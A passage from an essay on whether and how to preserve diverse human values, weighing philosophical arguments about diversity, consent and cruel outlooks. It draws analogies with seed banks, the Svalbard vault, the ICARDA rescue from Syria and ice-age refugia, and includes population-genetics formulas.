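All of these arguments treat diversity as useful. Baum and Owe ask whether it would be good even if it were of no use to anyone, and they test their intuitions with three thought experiments.

In a thought experiment by Baum and Owe, the universe is about to end, and humanity can save only what fits inside an indestructible capsule that nobody will ever open. They think it would be better to send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. Because those objects might matter only as relics of humanity, they replace them with imaginary ones, a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", about which people know only that they differ. Chance now decides what goes in, and Baum and Owe still hope for one of each. If the capsule carried passengers, they would also favour a group with diverse moral views, so long as everyone's life went equally well.

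The imaginary objects may bring back the insurance argument, because someone who knows nothing about blarghs might want one of each simply to avoid ending up with three of something worthless. The cup, the ball and the shoe are a fairer test, and with them the intuition favoring variety seems real but weak.

In another thought experiment, a box makes whatever people put into it as diverse as possible and changes nothing else. Baum and Owe see some appeal in a moderate amount of diversity, but lean towards the view that more is always better when all else is equal. They give the example of a box that gives everyone one common language and a second that nobody else speaks. With values, all else could not stay equal, because if no two people shared an outlook, there would be as many outlooks as possible but every value that depends on a community would have disappeared.

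The last experiment weighs diversity against other goods. A genie offers to rearrange the cosmos in the morally best way, which might mean repeating one blissful pattern of atoms everywhere. One of the two authors would use diversity only to break ties between equally good universes, while the other would give up a little well-being for it. Livermore goes further, arguing that the value of diverse experiences could justify protecting threatened cultures even if this somewhat reduced total well-being. Mosquera (2015), in *The harm they inflict when values conflict*, argues that diversity is not good in itself and that promoting it can seriously harm individuals, as when conservationists cull one species or reintroduce predators to protect an ecosystem.

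Baum and Owe describe a thought experiment by the philosopher Neil Levy that comes closer to the loss of values. An "assimilation machine" painlessly turns consenting members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority culture. They may be better off, since they gain the majority's advantages. Yet many people feel that something bad has happened when the minority culture disappears.

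Levy argues that the value of diversity cannot explain this feeling. If one of a thousand equally common cultures vanishes, the effective number of cultures falls by 0.1%, from 1,000 to 999. People who object to the machine seem to be mourning that particular culture. They may also object because the machine ends a disadvantage by changing the people who suffer from it, when the majority could have stopped imposing it. To isolate the loss of the culture, one would have to imagine members of a minority with no disadvantages entering the machine on a whim. The feeling is probably weaker in that case, though it may not vanish.

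The value of diversity for its own sake is therefore some reason to keep a reserve of outlooks if it is cheap, but very little reason if it is expensive. If Levy is right, which outlooks a reserve holds also matters more than how many, and someone has to judge which ones to include.

### Whether diversity can be counted

Heyd thinks this kind of judgement comes in much earlier, when anyone says that one group is more diverse than another. Nobody can say which of two rooms contains more things without first deciding what counts as a thing. If one supermarket stocks more kinds of soup and another stocks more brands of fewer kinds, no neutral measure shows which has the greater variety. Cultures are even harder to count because they overlap. One contributor to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy claims membership of four at once: Canadian, Ottawan, Jewish and academic.

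Heyd says this makes the argument circular. People defend a society or a habitat because it is diverse, but in calling it diverse they have already decided which differences are worth having. This problem goes deeper than Jost's question of where to draw the lines between types, because Heyd thinks values decide where the lines go. A secular curator might group all strict Calvinists together, while the Calvinists themselves would insist on several groups.

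Heyd concludes that we cannot judge whether one system is more diverse than another. That seems too strong. If a population loses an outlook and gains none, the number of distinct outlooks can only fall or stay the same, however one classifies them. Usually, though, new outlooks appear as old ones vanish, and then the comparison does depend on what one thinks matters.

He also argues that no single amount of diversity is optimal, just as no single population size is. Different purposes call for different standards, and these can conflict. A country that mixes many cultures may be lively and adaptable while the world as a whole loses distinct peoples. This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to *maximize* diversity than for the curators of a reserve, who only have to decide whether the next outlook is worth the resources needed to keep it.

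Heyd's remarks on reservations are harder to answer. People record and collect vanishing ways of life partly because they want to keep everything that might yield knowledge, which Heyd calls the archival motive. Those who collect for this reason accept that nobody will live that way again. In his view, zoos, gene banks and artificial tribal reservations satisfy curiosity but also "attest to the decline in actual diversity". He is too harsh on gene banks, since Chevallier barley did go back into the field. He is right almost by definition about stored records of values, since a library of outlooks that nobody holds adds nothing to a population's diversity and at best makes a later recovery possible.

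Heyd argues that the analogy between nature and culture cannot supply a reason to preserve either. People may feel awe at species because evolution took so long to produce them without human help, but that awe gives no reason to keep customs, which people made and may let die. People may also respect a culture for the effort and hopes of those who built it, but that respect gives no reason to preserve species, which no one built. So biology may show how to store something without showing that a value deserves to be stored.

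### Freedom to leave

Even if the loss of an outlook matters, it doesn't follow that anyone may preserve it. The philosopher Charles Taylor defended policies in Quebec meant to ensure that future generations would identify as French-speakers. In "Struggles for Recognition", an essay in *Multiculturalism* (1994), Jürgen Habermas replies that the ecologist's way of conserving species "cannot be transferred to cultures". People can protect a species without its consent, but a culture continues because it convinces the people who grow up in it, and they must be free to reject it. A state can make this possible by protecting people's right to live by their traditions, but guaranteeing a tradition's survival would take away the freedom that its survival depends on.

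Habermas claims that in cultures that have become "reflexive", only traditions open to criticism can last without coercion. By "reflexive" he means that members know other people live differently and can ask why they should not do the same. He applies this even to fairly closed groups such as the Pennsylvania Amish. The claim seems right for reflexive cultures. It is doubtful as a description of history in general, because many traditions have lasted for centuries among people who had no safe way to reject them or knew of no alternative.

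Protection can also freeze a culture. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) that people who try to preserve a culture tend to choose a favoured version and shield it from change, although cultures have always changed by trading, fighting and mixing with their neighbours. UNESCO likewise wants states to treat diversity as a living treasure rather than unchanging heritage, and its 2003 heritage convention develops this idea.

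In the same volume as Habermas's essay, K. Anthony Appiah worries that a whole generation that imposes its way of life on the next resembles parents who force a daughter into an arranged marriage. He still thinks parents can pass on values, since children begin with none of their own and any upbringing transmits some. A culture can survive without coercion if its descendants want to keep it. Heyd gives an example in which many did not. First-generation Jewish immigrants to America wanted Yiddish newspapers, but many of their children grew up reading English and had no interest in Yiddish ones.

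Appiah also imagines that Canada pays a group of unrelated people to carry on French Canadian culture on an island in the South Pacific. This would not satisfy the Québécois, who want their own descendants to continue it. The users of a reserve, by contrast, may not care who continues a practice as long as someone does. But the island would fail as a reserve too, at least at first, because its inhabitants would speak French only for the money. It might begin to succeed if their children came to love the language and would keep speaking it after the payments stopped.

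The best reply to all these critics is that a reserve can protect an option without binding anyone to it. A library of moral traditions doesn't force anyone to follow them. A living refuge can respect its members if they joined or stayed by choice, may change the practice, and can leave without ruin. Habermas objects to guaranteeing survival, which this kind of reserve does not do.

This reply works, but if members are free to leave, all of them may do so, and the outlook then survives only in records. Money can also constrain people less visibly. Appiah observes that group identities come with scripts for how a proper member behaves. A fund that paid communities to remain authentic would reward those who followed the script and make life harder for those who wanted to revise it. To respect members' consent, a refuge would have to keep supporting people who changed the practice its funders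 had hoped to preserve.

### Cruel values

Some vanished outlooks held that slavery was just, or that a family should kill a daughter who had disgraced it. They add as much to diversity as gentler outlooks do, and perhaps more by Stirling's measure, because they differ so much from what most people now believe.

Diversity may not always be worth keeping. Article 4 of UNESCO's declaration forbids anyone to invoke cultural diversity to infringe human rights. In a thought experiment, Baum and Owe imagine a capsule whose passengers must all suffer excruciating pain, and they tentatively prefer that everyone suffer the same kind. If they are right, variety among bad things has no value and may make matters worse.

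People have often been wrong about which outlooks were dangerous. Many Europeans in 1800 would have considered atheism and the political equality of women dangerous. The main reason to keep a reserve of values is to protect against such mistakes, and a reserve that kept only what its curators approved of would not protect against their own.

Separating records from refuges resolves most of the problem of preserving detestable values. A record can include outlooks that its curators detest, because nobody has to suffer for it to exist. American slaveholders left books and letters in which they defended slavery as natural and even kind. Readers can study how decent-seeming people persuaded themselves that slavery was right, and may recognise the same reasoning when it returns. A living refuge for slavery would require enslaving people, which would certainly and immediately harm them for an uncertain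 benefit to anyone else.

As with the duelling code, a record cannot put readers in the position of people who found slavery obviously right. That is mostly an advantage here, because it makes the outlook harder to restore. Health authorities treat smallpox similarly. Nobody has caught it since 1978, but two laboratories keep the virus for research. A record of cruel values also carries some risk, since propaganda can win new followers long after the people who wrote it are dead. That risk is a reason to store the record with replies from the victims and opponents of those values, but a weaker reason to destroy it, because people can reinvent cruel doctrines without an archive.

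People may also hold a cruel value without acting on it. A man can believe an insult deserves death and never fight anyone. A free society leaves him alone, but a reserve has no reason to recruit others like him when his testimony would be enough to record the belief.

The hard cases are communities that most outsiders would want to tolerate but that treat some of their own members harshly. It helps to ask who bears the hardship of a practice and whether they can refuse it. An adult who fasts for a month has chosen the hardship, but a girl whose parents arrange her marriage may not have. Appiah thinks the state should protect children's growing autonomy, even against their parents and churches. The right to leave, which makes a living refuge acceptable for adults, gives little protection to an eight-year-old.

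## Seed banks: what cold storage keeps and loses

A living refuge has to respect the people who live in it. Stored records avoid that problem, so storage would be the easier way to keep an outlook available if it worked on its own, as it does for most crops. *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault* (Asdal and Guarino, 2018) reports about 1,750 crop gene banks worldwide, and *Genebanks at Risk* puts their combined holdings at nearly 7.4 million accessions. An accession is a sample that a bank catalogues and looks after as one unit, such as the seed a collector got from one farmer. Cold storage works better for seeds than for almost anything else alive, but seed banks still lose some of what they store.

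### Sampling, drying and freezing

A collector who visits a field takes seed from only some of the plants, and may miss a gene variant that few of them carry. Suppose a variant accounts for a share $p$ of all the copies of its gene in the field. Each plant has two copies, so $n$ plants chosen at random have $2n$ between them, and the chance that none of these is the variant is

$$(1-p)^{2n}.$$

A sample of 30 plants has a chance of $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%, of missing a variant with a share of 5%. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) uses the same reasoning in its *Genebank Standards for Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture* (2014), which recommends sampling 30 plants if the species mates at random and 60 if it fertilises itself, as wheat and barley mostly do. The two copies in a self-fertilising plant are usually identical, so each plant counts as one copy.

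This rule protects common variants much better than rare ones. A sample of 30 plants has a 55% chance of missing a variant with a frequency of 1%, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 150 plants.

The same arithmetic applies to interviews that record people's outlooks, except that each person usually has one outlook, so the exponent is $n$. Sixty interviews have a 55% chance of missing an outlook that 1% of the population holds. The risk is higher if the interviewer talks mainly to members of a few families, because the formula assumes independent draws. Finding a single holder also achieves less than finding a single plant, because a breeder can multiply one plant until it fills a field, while the one surviving member of a congregation can describe its worship but cannot hold a service alone.

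Collectors also record where the plants grew, in what habitat and how many they sampled. FAO suggests interviewing farmers about how they grow and use the crop, since the seed does not contain that knowledge. The seed should reach a drying room within three to five days. Staff dry it slowly there at 5 to 20 °C and 10 to 25% relative humidity, then seal it in airtight packets and freeze it at about −18 °C. Many banks divide their seed between a base collection, which they rarely open, and an active collection at 5 to 10 °C, from which they supply breeders and researchers.

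Staff then have to check that the seed is alive. *Biodiversity on ice* (Ireland, 2025) describes how they do this at Kew's Millennium Seed Bank in Sussex, which holds seeds from more than 40,000 species. They X-ray a sample of each collection to look for insect larvae and missing embryos. After at least a month in the freezer, they try to germinate some of the seeds, but the right conditions can be hard to find. An alpine seed may need three months of cold before it will sprout, and the bank runs one incubator at 40 °C and another at 0 °C. A seed that fails to sprout may be dead, or the staff may not have found the right conditions.

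### How long dried seed lasts

Drying and cooling keep seeds alive by slowing down the chemical reactions that age them. In 1980 the seed scientists Richard Ellis and Eric Roberts published equations that predict how long a batch will last. The seeds in a batch die at different times, and their lifespans roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ days. After $t$ days in storage,

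$$v = K_i - \frac{t}{\sigma},$$

where $v$ is the share of seeds still alive, converted into standard deviations on the bell curve, and $K_i$ is its value at the start. For example, $v$ is 2.05 when 98% of the seeds are alive and 0 when half are. The spread $\sigma$ depends on the seeds' moisture content $m$, as a percentage of their weight, and the temperature $T$ in degrees Celsius:

$$\log_{10}\sigma = K_E - C_W\log_{10} m - C_H T - C_Q T^2 .$$

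The four constants vary between species. For barley, Ellis and Roberts estimated $K_E = 9.983$, $C_W = 5.896$, $C_H = 0.040$ and $C_Q = 0.000428$. With those numbers, a batch of barley that starts at 98% viability takes the following times to fall to 83%:

| Moisture content | At 20 °C | At −18 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 16 months | 47 years |
| 6% | 79 years | 2,800 years |

Halving the seed's moisture makes it last about 60 times as long, and moving it from a warm room to a freezer makes it last about 36 times as long. A bank with an unreliable electricity supply can therefore make its seed last much longer by drying it well.

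The figure of 2,800 years is an extrapolation, and banks should not plan around it. FAO notes that few data exist on long storage at low temperatures, that seed lifespan varies even between batches of the same species, and that every container leaks eventually. Under its standards, banks should regrow an accession once viability has fallen to 85% of its starting value, which is the fall from 98% to 83% in the table. They should also test the seed after a third of the time the equations predict for this fall, and at least every 40 years. The European plant conservation network ECPGR repeats these rules in its *Maize Crop specific standards* (2025).

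Like seed banks, archives of human culture have rules about humidity and temperature, but few have anything like a germination test. A curator can check that a book is legible without learning whether anyone still understands it. To test understanding, curators could give new readers a record of some outlook, ask them how people with that outlook would judge a case the record does not mention, and compare their answers with those of people who know the outlook well. Once those people have died, nobody can check the answers as reliably, so curators would have to start testing while the outlook still had followers.

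### What regeneration changes

Regeneration replaces old seed with new, but the new seed may differ from the old. Banks regenerate seed when viability falls to 85%, while most of the seeds are still alive, partly because the seeds that die first may not be a random sample. Suppose an accession contains equal numbers of two types, and after decades in the freezer, 90% of one type germinate but only 70% of the other. The longer-lived type now makes up 56% of the seedlings. After five such rounds, its share would reach 78% without anyone selecting for it.

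When a seed bank regrows its seed, the growing conditions favour some plants over others. If staff grow wheat from a cold valley at a research station on a warm plain, the plants that suit the plain will leave the most seed. Insects can also bring in pollen from the next plot, a worker can mix up two labels, and in a small plot some variants disappear by chance. FAO therefore advises banks to regrow seed as seldom as they can, use many plants, and control pollination.

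People who translate or edit old texts for new readers face a similar problem. An editor who shortens a collection of sermons will tend to keep the passages that still seem wise, and the next editor may work from the shortened version. Scholars can correct this if somebody has kept the original, but a seed bank's original seeds eventually die.

### Svalbard and the need for copies

Freezing does not protect a collection from floods, fires or wars. *Genebanks at Risk* reports that a 2011 flood destroyed some of the 20,000 unique rice accessions in Thailand's national gene bank. San Diego's Frozen Zoo once kept all its animal cells in a single tank and lost the tank, along with 300 to 350 samples. Its curator told Ireland that the zoo now keeps two sets, a 40-minute drive apart.

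The backup of last resort for crop seeds is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which the Norwegian government opened in 2008 inside a mountain on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. It held 1,401,285 samples in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Svalbard Seed Vault stores over 1.4 mln seed samples* (2026). That month the John Innes Centre, which had kept the Chevallier barley, deposited the entire British national oat collection. Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reports that 21 gene banks added more than 16,000 samples in October. More than 130 gene banks now have seed there.

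Unlike an ordinary seed bank, the Svalbard vault doesn't supply breeders, test seeds or regrow them. Depositors still own their seed, and only they may open or withdraw their boxes, a rule that *A Critical Review of the Current Global Ex Situ Conservation System* calls the black-box system. Depositors also have to monitor the matching seed in their own collections and send fresh copies when it ages. If a gene bank stops doing this, its seed in Svalbard will keep ageing without anyone noticing. The collection is therefore safe only as long as many other institutions keep working. The Arctic site isn't perfectly secure either. Meltwater from the permafrost flooded the entrance in 2017, though it did no lasting damage to the collection.

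Collins and Grierson worried about who would curate a reserve of human culture, and the black-box system partly answers that concern. A community could seal an account of its values, keep ownership of it and decide who may read it, and the vault's operators would never have to judge the contents. But the system depends on the depositor being there to ask for the boxes back. People would need a reserve of values most after a community had dissolved and could no longer ask. Depositors would have to name heirs, or set a date or condition for strangers to open the record.

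### The collection that came back

The vault's design has had one large test. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept 141,052 accessions at Tel Hadia, near Aleppo, Syria. This was the largest collection of crops from the Fertile Crescent, where people first farmed wheat and barley. ICARDA began sending copies to Svalbard as soon as the vault opened, and more than 100,000 copies were there when war broke out in 2011.

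Most of ICARDA's staff left Syria in 2012. A few Syrians stayed and shipped another 14,363 accessions to Svalbard by early 2014. They also sent Turkey 13,939 accessions that had no copy anywhere else. The last of them had to leave Tel Hadia later in 2014, and ICARDA lost access to the site in September 2015. By then Svalbard held 116,476 of its accessions, or 83% of the collection.

ICARDA decided to rebuild in two places. Morocco took most of the cultivated wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas, and Lebanon took most of the beans, forage plants and wild relatives of crops. ICARDA lists the accessions it withdrew from the vault as follows:

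| Year | To Lebanon | To Morocco | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,781 | 29,290 | 38,071 |
| 2017 | 19,891 | 34,465 | 54,356 |
| 2019 | 7,615 | 16,434 | 24,049 |
| All years | 36,287 | 80,189 | 116,476 |

Each packet held too few seeds to share with breeders, so staff had to grow more first. They sowed the first batch in November 2015 and harvested new seed in 2016. By September 2017 they had put fresh seed of more than 20,000 accessions back in the vault, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco*. From 2016 they regrew more than 30,000 samples a year. Cereals were fairly easy to grow in bulk, but plants that need pollen from another plant had to grow in isolation cages, where bumblebees could pollinate them without bringing in pollen from other varieties.

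The vault's coordinator said that every sample had germinated well. The Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* (2020) reports that ICARDA lost only 1,657 accessions to the war, about 1.2% of the collection, and that rebuilding was expected to continue until at least 2030. In March 2026 the head of ICARDA's genetic resources team said that the whole original collection left at Tel Hadia was gone, according to a Syrian news report republished by Italy's trade agency, ITA (2026). ICARDA is now repairing the site.

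This is impressive evidence that distant copies work, but we can learn little from it about long storage. Every packet ICARDA withdrew had been in the vault for less than twelve years, and well-dried cereal seed should last much longer than that. The rescue also depended on ICARDA's staff, who survived and knew how to grow each crop, on two countries that gave them land, and on donors who paid for years of work. The seed went to gene banks whose users still wanted it, so ICARDA never had to persuade anyone that barley was worth growing. People who revived a lapsed outlook, however, would have to convince others to live by it.

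Syria has since recovered much older seed from a different source. *Siria recupera semillas de trigo de hace un siglo* (Alawi, 2026) reports that the country's agricultural research authority received 231 accessions of bread wheat in November 2026 with the help of the John Innes Centre. Arthur Watkins, a Cambridge researcher, had gathered them in the 1920s as part of a collection from 32 countries. Only five of the 231 originally came from Syria. The authority wants to use the old wheat to breed new varieties that cope better with a changing climate, rather than to bring back the farming of the 1920s.

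### Seed in the bank and seed in the field

While seed sits in a freezer, the same variety may keep changing in farmers' fields. *Conserving Plants in Gene Banks and Nature* describes stored seed as a "genetic snapshot", adapted to the conditions in which it was collected. Colin Khoury, who studies crop diversity, told the writer of a Long Now essay (2024) that putting everything in a seed bank amounts to "freezing diversity". He thinks it is hubris to assume the bank already holds everything the future will need.

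Yves Vigouroux and colleagues (2011) compared pearl millet collected across Niger in 1976 with millet collected from the same villages in 2003. The region had suffered repeated droughts in between. When they grew both sets together over three seasons, the 2003 millet completed its life cycle sooner and had smaller plants and spikes. A gene variant linked to early flowering had also become more common, by more than chance could explain. Early flowering helps when the rains stop early, so a farmer who received only the 1976 seed would miss an adaptation that farmers and drought had produced since.

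Yet the total diversity of the millet had hardly changed. *Genetic diversity and selection signatures in maize landraces compared across 50 years* reports a similar result in Mexico. The researchers traced families in the state of Morelos who had given maize to a gene bank in 1967, and collected the maize that some of them still grew. The stored and living maize were about equally diverse, but parts of the genome showed signs of selection in the fields, consistent with the farmers' preference for large ears and wide kernels. The comparison could include only families who had kept their maize. For varieties that other families gave up, the bank may hold the only seed left.

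Fields can also lose useful variants that a bank has kept. *Conserving Plants in Gene Banks and Nature* cites a study of traditional Moroccan barleys, some of which had been in a gene bank since 1985 while farmers kept growing the others. When researchers exposed both to current strains of powdery mildew, the stored barley resisted some strains better because it still had rare resistance genes that had vanished from the fields.

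Other banked seed has changed more than its keepers intended. Daniela Soleri and Steven Smith (1995) studied two varieties of maize that Hopi farmers in Arizona had kept planting and that gene banks had stored. When they grew the farmers' seed and the banks' seed together, the plants differed in form and timing of growth. Soleri and Smith argued that the banked maize had itself changed, through chance and unintended selection when the banks regrew it. Without unchanged original seed for comparison, nobody can tell exactly how much of the difference arose in the banks and how much in the fields.

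This evidence favours keeping varieties in both places. It also suggests that keeping an outlook pure would be difficult, since a community that still practises it will adapt it, and the people who copy its records may alter them. Adaptation is not necessarily a loss. Solina, an old Italian wheat, survives in the hills of Abruzzo because people there still want its flour for traditional foods, according to *Long-Term In Situ Conservation Drove Microevolution of Solina d'Abruzzo Wheat*. It has evolved there under cultivation, and farmers there still call it Solina.

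### Growing ancestors beside descendants

In a resurrection experiment, biologists measure how a plant population has evolved by growing plants from stored seeds beside the population's living descendants. Both groups get the same soil, light and water, so any consistent difference between them should come from their genes.

Steven Franks, Sheina Sim and Arthur Weis (2007) did this with field mustard from southern California. They had seed from 1997, when conditions were wet, and from 2004, after several years of drought. They first bred plants from both years in a greenhouse, so that the seeds they compared were equally fresh and came from mothers raised in the same conditions. The descendants, collected only seven years after their ancestors, flowered 1.9 days earlier in one population and 8.6 days earlier in the other. Crosses between ancestors and descendants flowered at intermediate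 times, as expected if the difference was genetic.

This method can only sample seeds that survive storage. If they differ from those that die, the revived ancestors will misrepresent the population they came from. Weis (2018) called the missing plants the "invisible fraction". The bias is hard to correct afterwards, but collectors can limit it by storing many fresh seeds in good conditions and recording which plant each one came from.

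Project Baseline, a seed bank in the United States, stores seed as a baseline for studying later changes in wild plants. Its founders collected seed from 61 wild species and more than 800 populations, mostly in places likely to stay undeveloped, and stored the seed of each mother plant separately. Over about 50 years, biologists will withdraw samples and grow them beside plants from the same sites. The bank isn't meant to save these species, many of which are common. Its founders had to build it before they knew which changes would be interesting.

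Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues (2007) revived water fleas and a bacterium that infects them from layers of mud at the bottom of a Belgian pond, where the fleas' eggs and the bacterium's spores had lain dormant. They hatched water fleas from different layers and exposed them to bacteria from the same layer, an earlier one and a later one. On average, the bacteria were best at infecting water fleas from their own layer. The two species had kept evolving in response to each other, which the researchers could not have seen by reviving the water fleas alone.

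Likewise, we may need to know an outlook's rivals to understand it fully. Someone who read only the defenders of religious toleration in seventeenth-century England might wonder why they kept answering the charge that toleration would destroy the state, and would find the reason in their opponents' pamphlets. A reserve meant for measurement should therefore store all sides of past arguments, including positions nobody would want to revive.

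Resurrection experiments are the closest biological parallel to a yardstick for values, but stored seeds can be used for tests their collectors never thought of, which historical records don't allow. Franks and colleagues could have grown their 1997 mustard seeds in salty soil or extra carbon dioxide to see how mustard from that year responded. A survey from 1997 contains answers only to the questions it included. To learn what people thought then about another issue, a researcher has to infer it from their other answers, because nobody can interview the respondents as they were in 1997. The vintage language model in the experiment by Yakura and colleagues can be asked new questions, but no surviving person of the period can check its answers.

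Records also provide no common garden, the shared plot that lets biologists separate a change in the plants from a change in their surroundings. Suppose people in 1900 condemned divorce far more than people do now. They may have cared more about the marriage vow itself, or they may have cared about the same things as people today but lived when divorce could easily leave a woman destitute. To tell these apart in the way Franks did, a researcher would have to bring people from 1900 into a society where divorced women can support themselves, and ask them again. Historians can partly separate the two explanations by comparing wealthy women with poor ones, or by studying the arguments people made at the time, which is a good reason to store those arguments as well as the verdicts.

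### What the model requires

Seed banks depend on some unusual facts about seeds. A barley grain is small, and it can leave the field without losing anything it needs to grow. It contains a full set of genetic instructions, so the staff at Norwich could grow Chevallier without knowing how to build a barley plant. It is also well known that a grain needs water, warmth and air to sprout, and anybody can see within days whether it has.

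Few values come in separate units, as seeds do. One person alone may hold the sense that breaking a promise is shameful, but the duelling code needed a whole class of men to enforce it, and readers must already know what honour is to understand its written rules. There is also no agreed sign that a value has been revived. If enthusiasts met at dawn with pistols and followed every rule, an observer could not tell from the ceremony whether they held the value or were only acting it out. The observer would have to see what they did when acting honourably meant giving something up.

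The Millennium Seed Bank's curation manager told Ireland that perhaps 8% of seeds can't be banked because drying kills them. Sarah Wyse, John Dickie and Kathy Willis (2018) estimated the proportion at 36% among critically endangered species, so seed banking fails more often for the plants that most need it. Scientists can preserve some of these species by freezing embryos or shoot tips in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, but each species may need its own technique.

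Cocoa is one of these plants, and conservationists keep its varieties mainly as living trees, in collections that FAO calls field gene banks. These collections take up land, and their keepers have to weed them, protect them from pests and storms, and replant them as they age. FAO describes them as costly and recommends frozen copies as a backup where the technique exists. A value that depends on practice and company is more like cocoa than barley, because it lasts only where people keep practicing it together.

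## Refugia: populations that survive by living on

Between about 25,000 and 17,000 years ago, during the last ice age, cold and drought kept trees out of most of Europe. They survived in refugia, small areas with favourable conditions, many of them in Iberia, Italy and the Balkans. Some of these populations spread north again when the climate warmed. A refugium is the natural counterpart of a living refuge for values because its population, unlike stored seed, keeps breeding and adapting. The population that leaves is therefore always somewhat different from the one that entered.

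### What counts as a refugium

Keppel, Van Niel and colleagues (2012), in *Refugia*, define refugia as habitats that living things "retreat to, persist in and can potentially expand from" as conditions change. They use *refuge* for shelter that works for minutes to decades, such as a burrow where an animal escapes a predator, whereas a refugium works for millennia. A living refuge for values would have to be more like a refugium, since it must outlast the people who start it.

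Some species find a refugium within the range they already occupy (*in situ*), while others have to move to one outside it (*ex situ*, here meaning a wild habitat, not a gene bank). Human communities have done both. The Amish began in Europe, and many emigrated to Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century. The congregations that stayed behind gradually merged with other churches, the last in 1937, so the Amish now survive only outside their original range.

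Conservationists also look for places that will stay habitable as the climate warms. *Managing Climate Change Refugia for Climate Adaptation* (Morelli, Daly and colleagues, 2016) describes valleys where cold air settles, deep lakes that warm slowly, and streams that groundwater keeps cool enough for trout. These places can lose their protection if, for example, people pump out the groundwater. Human refuges can also depend on something outsiders control. Amish children can leave school after the eighth grade because the US Supreme Court allowed it in 1972, and a later court or legislature could make that harder.

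Ice-age refugia worked because the ice eventually retreated, but today's warming goes in one direction, and Keppel and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the old climate will ever return. Morelli and colleagues therefore present refugia as a way to gain time, and a later paper, *Climate‐change refugia* (Morelli, Barrows and colleagues, 2020), describes them as "slow lanes" rather than places where nothing changes. *Incorporating Refugia Capacity in Assessing Plant Climate Vulnerability* reports that between 7% and 58% of an alpine plant species' populations grow in refugia under a moderate warming scenario, depending on the species, but only 0.7% to 25% do under a severe one. *Protected area designation and management in a world of climate change* says that refugia that eventually become too warm can still help, because species can spread from them to better sites in the meantime.

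The same uncertainty applies to a refuge for values. If AI narrows values only while most people rely on a few similar systems, a community could wait until that changes. If the pressure is permanent, the community gains time, but somebody has to use it to find another way to preserve the community's values.

### Where the variety is

Biologists long expected genetic variety to be greatest in refugia and to decline with distance from them, because each new population begins with a few seeds that carry only part of the variety of their source population. Petit, Aguinagalde and colleagues (2003), in *Glacial refugia*, tested this on 22 species of European trees and shrubs. They sampled about ten plants of each species in the same 25 forests and compared their chloroplast DNA. In flowering plants, this DNA usually comes from the mother alone, so only seeds carry it to new places, and it records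 the routes a species took as it spread.

The forests with the most distinctive trees were in Corsica, Italy and the Balkans, in or near the old refugia. But the forests with the most variety within them were further north, in central France, southern Germany and Slovakia, probably because trees from separate refugia met and mixed there. Petit and colleagues mention two other possible explanations: trees in newly colonised areas may have evolved to spread their seed further, and some southern populations may have lost variety as their habitat broke up.

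Species differed greatly in how much of their variety lay between forests rather than within them. The figure was only 9% for goat willow, whose fluffy seeds blow a long way, and 100% for hornbeam. The researchers found four hornbeam variants in Europe, but never two in the same forest.

Mixing increased the variety within northern forests by combining existing variants, which had arisen or survived in populations that were apart for a long time. A forest in France could gain variety this way only because those populations had become different. Petit and colleagues therefore advise conservationists to value the southern forests for their uniqueness, even though many contain little variety.

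The two imaginary villages described earlier show the same pattern. When their people mix, each village gains outlooks, but the villages become alike. Someone counting outlooks street by street would find far more in London than in a remote Hebridean parish where nearly everyone belongs to one strict church. That is a poor reason to neglect the parish, since London may have its few members of that church only because the parish keeps producing them.

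### What small populations lose

Isolation makes populations distinctive but also reduces the genetic variety within them. In each generation, some individuals leave many offspring and others leave none, partly by luck, so the frequencies of gene variants change randomly, a process called genetic drift. Hedrick's *Genetic Drift* illustrates this with four simulated populations of 20 individuals, each starting with two variants of a gene in equal numbers. Within 30 generations, one population had lost the first variant and another had lost the second.

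Biologists measure the loss by heterozygosity, $H$, the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ. After $t$ generations of isolation,

$$H_t = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^t .$$

A population with $N_e = 50$ loses about 18% of its heterozygosity in 20 generations, and one with $N_e = 500$ loses about 2%. For people, 20 generations is around 500 years.

$N_e$ is the *effective* population size, which is often much smaller than the head count. If one male elephant seal fathers all the pups in a colony, the effective size cannot exceed 4, however many females there are. Bad years also lower it sharply. A population that numbers 10, then 100, then 1,000 has an average size of 370, but undergoes as much genetic drift as if it had 27 members throughout.

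A tradition can have a small effective size too. If two teachers instruct all the children in a community of a thousand, the next generation inherits whatever those two remember and care about. The comparison is loose, because people choose what to copy and can use a book to correct a teacher. Chance probably matters most for things nobody writes down or argues over, such as the tone a parent uses when forgiving a child.

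### Several refuges or one

Drift gives a reason to keep several separate refuges. As Hedrick explains, drift alone eventually leaves an isolated population with a single variant of each gene, and the chance that a given variant wins is its starting frequency $p$. One refuge therefore ends up with one variant. With $k$ refuges that drift independently, the chance that both of two variants survive somewhere is

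$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k .$$

Each refuge eventually keeps only one variant, but different refuges can keep different ones. With ten refuges, the chance that both variants survive somewhere is 99.8% if they start equally common, and 65% if one starts at 10%.

In experiments, fruit flies kept for 50 generations in several small populations and then pooled had more genetic diversity than flies from one population of the same total size. *Fenced and Fragmented* reports a similar pattern in South Africa's lions. The lions in each small fenced reserve had less genetic diversity than those in Kruger National Park, but the reserves' combined diversity was much closer to Kruger's. Managers had stocked some reserves with lions from different regions, so separation was not the only reason for this combined diversity.

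The advantage depends on the refuges lasting. Whitlock and Barton's *The effective size of a subdivided population* (1997) shows mathematically that if a few successful populations keep refilling the gaps left by others that die out, the whole can lose variety faster than an undivided population would. Ten villages with ten different customs are a good reserve, but a much poorer one if the villages empty one by one and settlers from the largest move in.

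### How much contact is too much

Small populations also suffer from inbreeding, which conservationists treat by bringing in outsiders. *Is now the time?*, a review about brook trout, cites an analysis by Richard Frankham in which nearly 93% of 156 studies found that this helped. But in *Tests of evolutionary and genetic rescue using flour beetles*, ten generations of migration brought no detectable gain in fitness, perhaps because the newcomers were less suited to the heat the residents had adapted to.

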